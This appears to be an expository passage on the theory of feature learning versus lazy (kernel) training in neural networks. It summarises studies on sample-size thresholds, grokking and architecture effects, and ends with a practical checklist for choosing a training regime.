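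Results from 2025 and 2026 show that feature learning often starts abruptly as the number of examples grows. *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning* (Göring, Nam and colleagues, 2025) studies finite-width networks using Bayesian mean-field theory, in which each neuron is a sample from a distribution that the data reweight. At infinite width with NTK scaling, the theory reduces to kernel ridge regression, and the network's overlap with a parity target rises smoothly with more data. At finite width, the overlap is zero up to a critical number of examples and then jumps.

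Networks of 512 ReLU neurons trained with noise showed the same jump. The theory predicted roughly where it occurs but greatly underestimated how fast the error falls afterwards. Göring and colleagues attribute the difference to a self-reinforcing process that the theory's averaging removes. Neurons that happen to align better with the target receive larger updates and soon fit most of it. This leaves a smaller residual for the other neurons, so weight decay dominates their updates.

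The theory matched the measured learning curves after it was corrected to give each input coordinate its own adjustable variance in the weight distribution. This correction suits targets that depend on a few coordinates, but a target that depends on a direction between the coordinate axes would need a different one.

Montanari and Wang computed a threshold for plain gradient descent, measured in examples per input dimension. They train only the input weights of a network with a fixed number of neurons. Gradient descent finds some hidden directions easily, in a number of steps that doesn't depend on the input dimension $d$. Others are hard to find because the gradient carries no information about them. For example, if the target treats two hidden coordinates symmetrically, the direction of their sum is easy to find and the direction of their difference is hard.

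The network can still find a hard direction if the loss curves downwards along it, because a small random component in that direction then grows. Whether the loss curves downwards depends on $n/d$. For the target $(q\cdot x)^2$ and a single neuron with a smooth ReLU-like activation, the predicted threshold is $n/d \approx 6.0$, while the best efficient algorithms need only 0.5. With $d=5{,}000$, these ratios correspond to 30,000 and 2,500 examples. Two methods that both need order $d$ examples can therefore differ by a factor of twelve, though a better initialization removes much of this gap.

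In a run with $n/d=17.5$, the training loss fell first, and the test loss dropped only later, when the neuron turned towards $q$. This delayed improvement, known as grokking, takes longer as $n/d$ approaches the threshold from above. Montanari and Wang proved the change in curvature, but the link between that change and success over longer training rests on a heuristic argument and on simulations with up to 4,000 dimensions.

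*The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* describes the network at the end of noisy training. For Gaussian inputs and a target with $M$ hidden directions, the neurons gather in narrow clusters around those directions when the noise level $1/\beta$ is below a sharp threshold of order one, even though the entropy term in the objective penalises concentration. Above the threshold, they do not. In the clustered case, the squared error is of order $Md/n$ up to logarithms, which is the best possible rate. The result assumes that the activation matches the form of the target, and the rate does not account for how long training takes.

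### Where lazy training predicts better

All the separations above use targets with a few hidden directions, a structure that moving neurons exploit. Real tasks may lack this structure, and Abbe and colleagues acknowledge that the tangent kernel can be competitive. In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Spigler and colleagues varied the output scale and width of deep networks on four image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10. Fully connected networks generally predicted better in the lazy regime, while convolutional networks generally did better in the feature-learning regime.

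In *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*, Petrini, Cagnetta and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation for why feature learning can perform worse. Feature learning tends to build the fit from few distinct neurons, as expected when the variation norm is small. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a whole hyperplane. If the target varies smoothly in the direction normal to that hyperplane, the crease adds an error that a sum over many evenly spread neurons would smooth out. Images have many such directions, because small deformations do not change what an image shows. In their experiments, feature learning gave sparser representations and less smooth predictors, which they consider a plausible cause of the worse performance.

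They also tested regression on random functions on the sphere, where methods that do not learn features generalised better. This agrees with the fact that kernel regression gives the lowest possible expected squared error when the target is drawn from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel, so moving the neurons cannot improve on it. Such a target has independent random coefficients on all $N_k$ harmonics of each degree, so no method can learn it from order $d$ examples.

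Later tests support the idea that architecture affects whether kernels or finite networks do better. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, found that infinite-width kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks but did worse than finite convolutional networks. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that in several realistic settings, error fell faster with dataset size for trained networks than for their tangent kernels, so a kernel that does better on a small dataset may do worse on a larger one.

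### A checklist for a given task

1. Compare the number of examples $n$ with $d^k/k!$ for the highest polynomial degree $k$ that matters. If $n$ is much larger, a fixed kernel is probably enough. With $d=100$ and $n=20{,}000$, it can learn the quadratic part of a target but at most 12 percent of a cubic part that depends on one direction.
2. Check whether a few directions matter. Train one network, compute the gradient of its output with respect to the input at many inputs, and average the outer products of these gradients. A few dominant eigenvalues favour the mean-field regime, and a flat spectrum favours the lazy one.
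3. Look for a staircase. If low-degree parts of the target involve the relevant directions one at a time, expect mean-field training to need order $d$ examples. If several directions appear only together, as in a parity, expect a long plateau and a larger dataset, and reuse the examples.
4. Compute $n/d$. Below a threshold that depends on the task and the network, and that was about 6 in the phase-retrieval example, moving neurons may fit the training data without finding the hidden directions.
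5. Consider the architecture and the symmetries of the data. For fully connected networks on raw images, try lazy training first. For convolutional networks, start with feature learning.
6. Train at a small and a large output scale on several dataset sizes, and plot the test error against $n$ on logarithmic axes. Compare the slopes as well as the errors, since the regime with the steeper slope will win if enough data become available.
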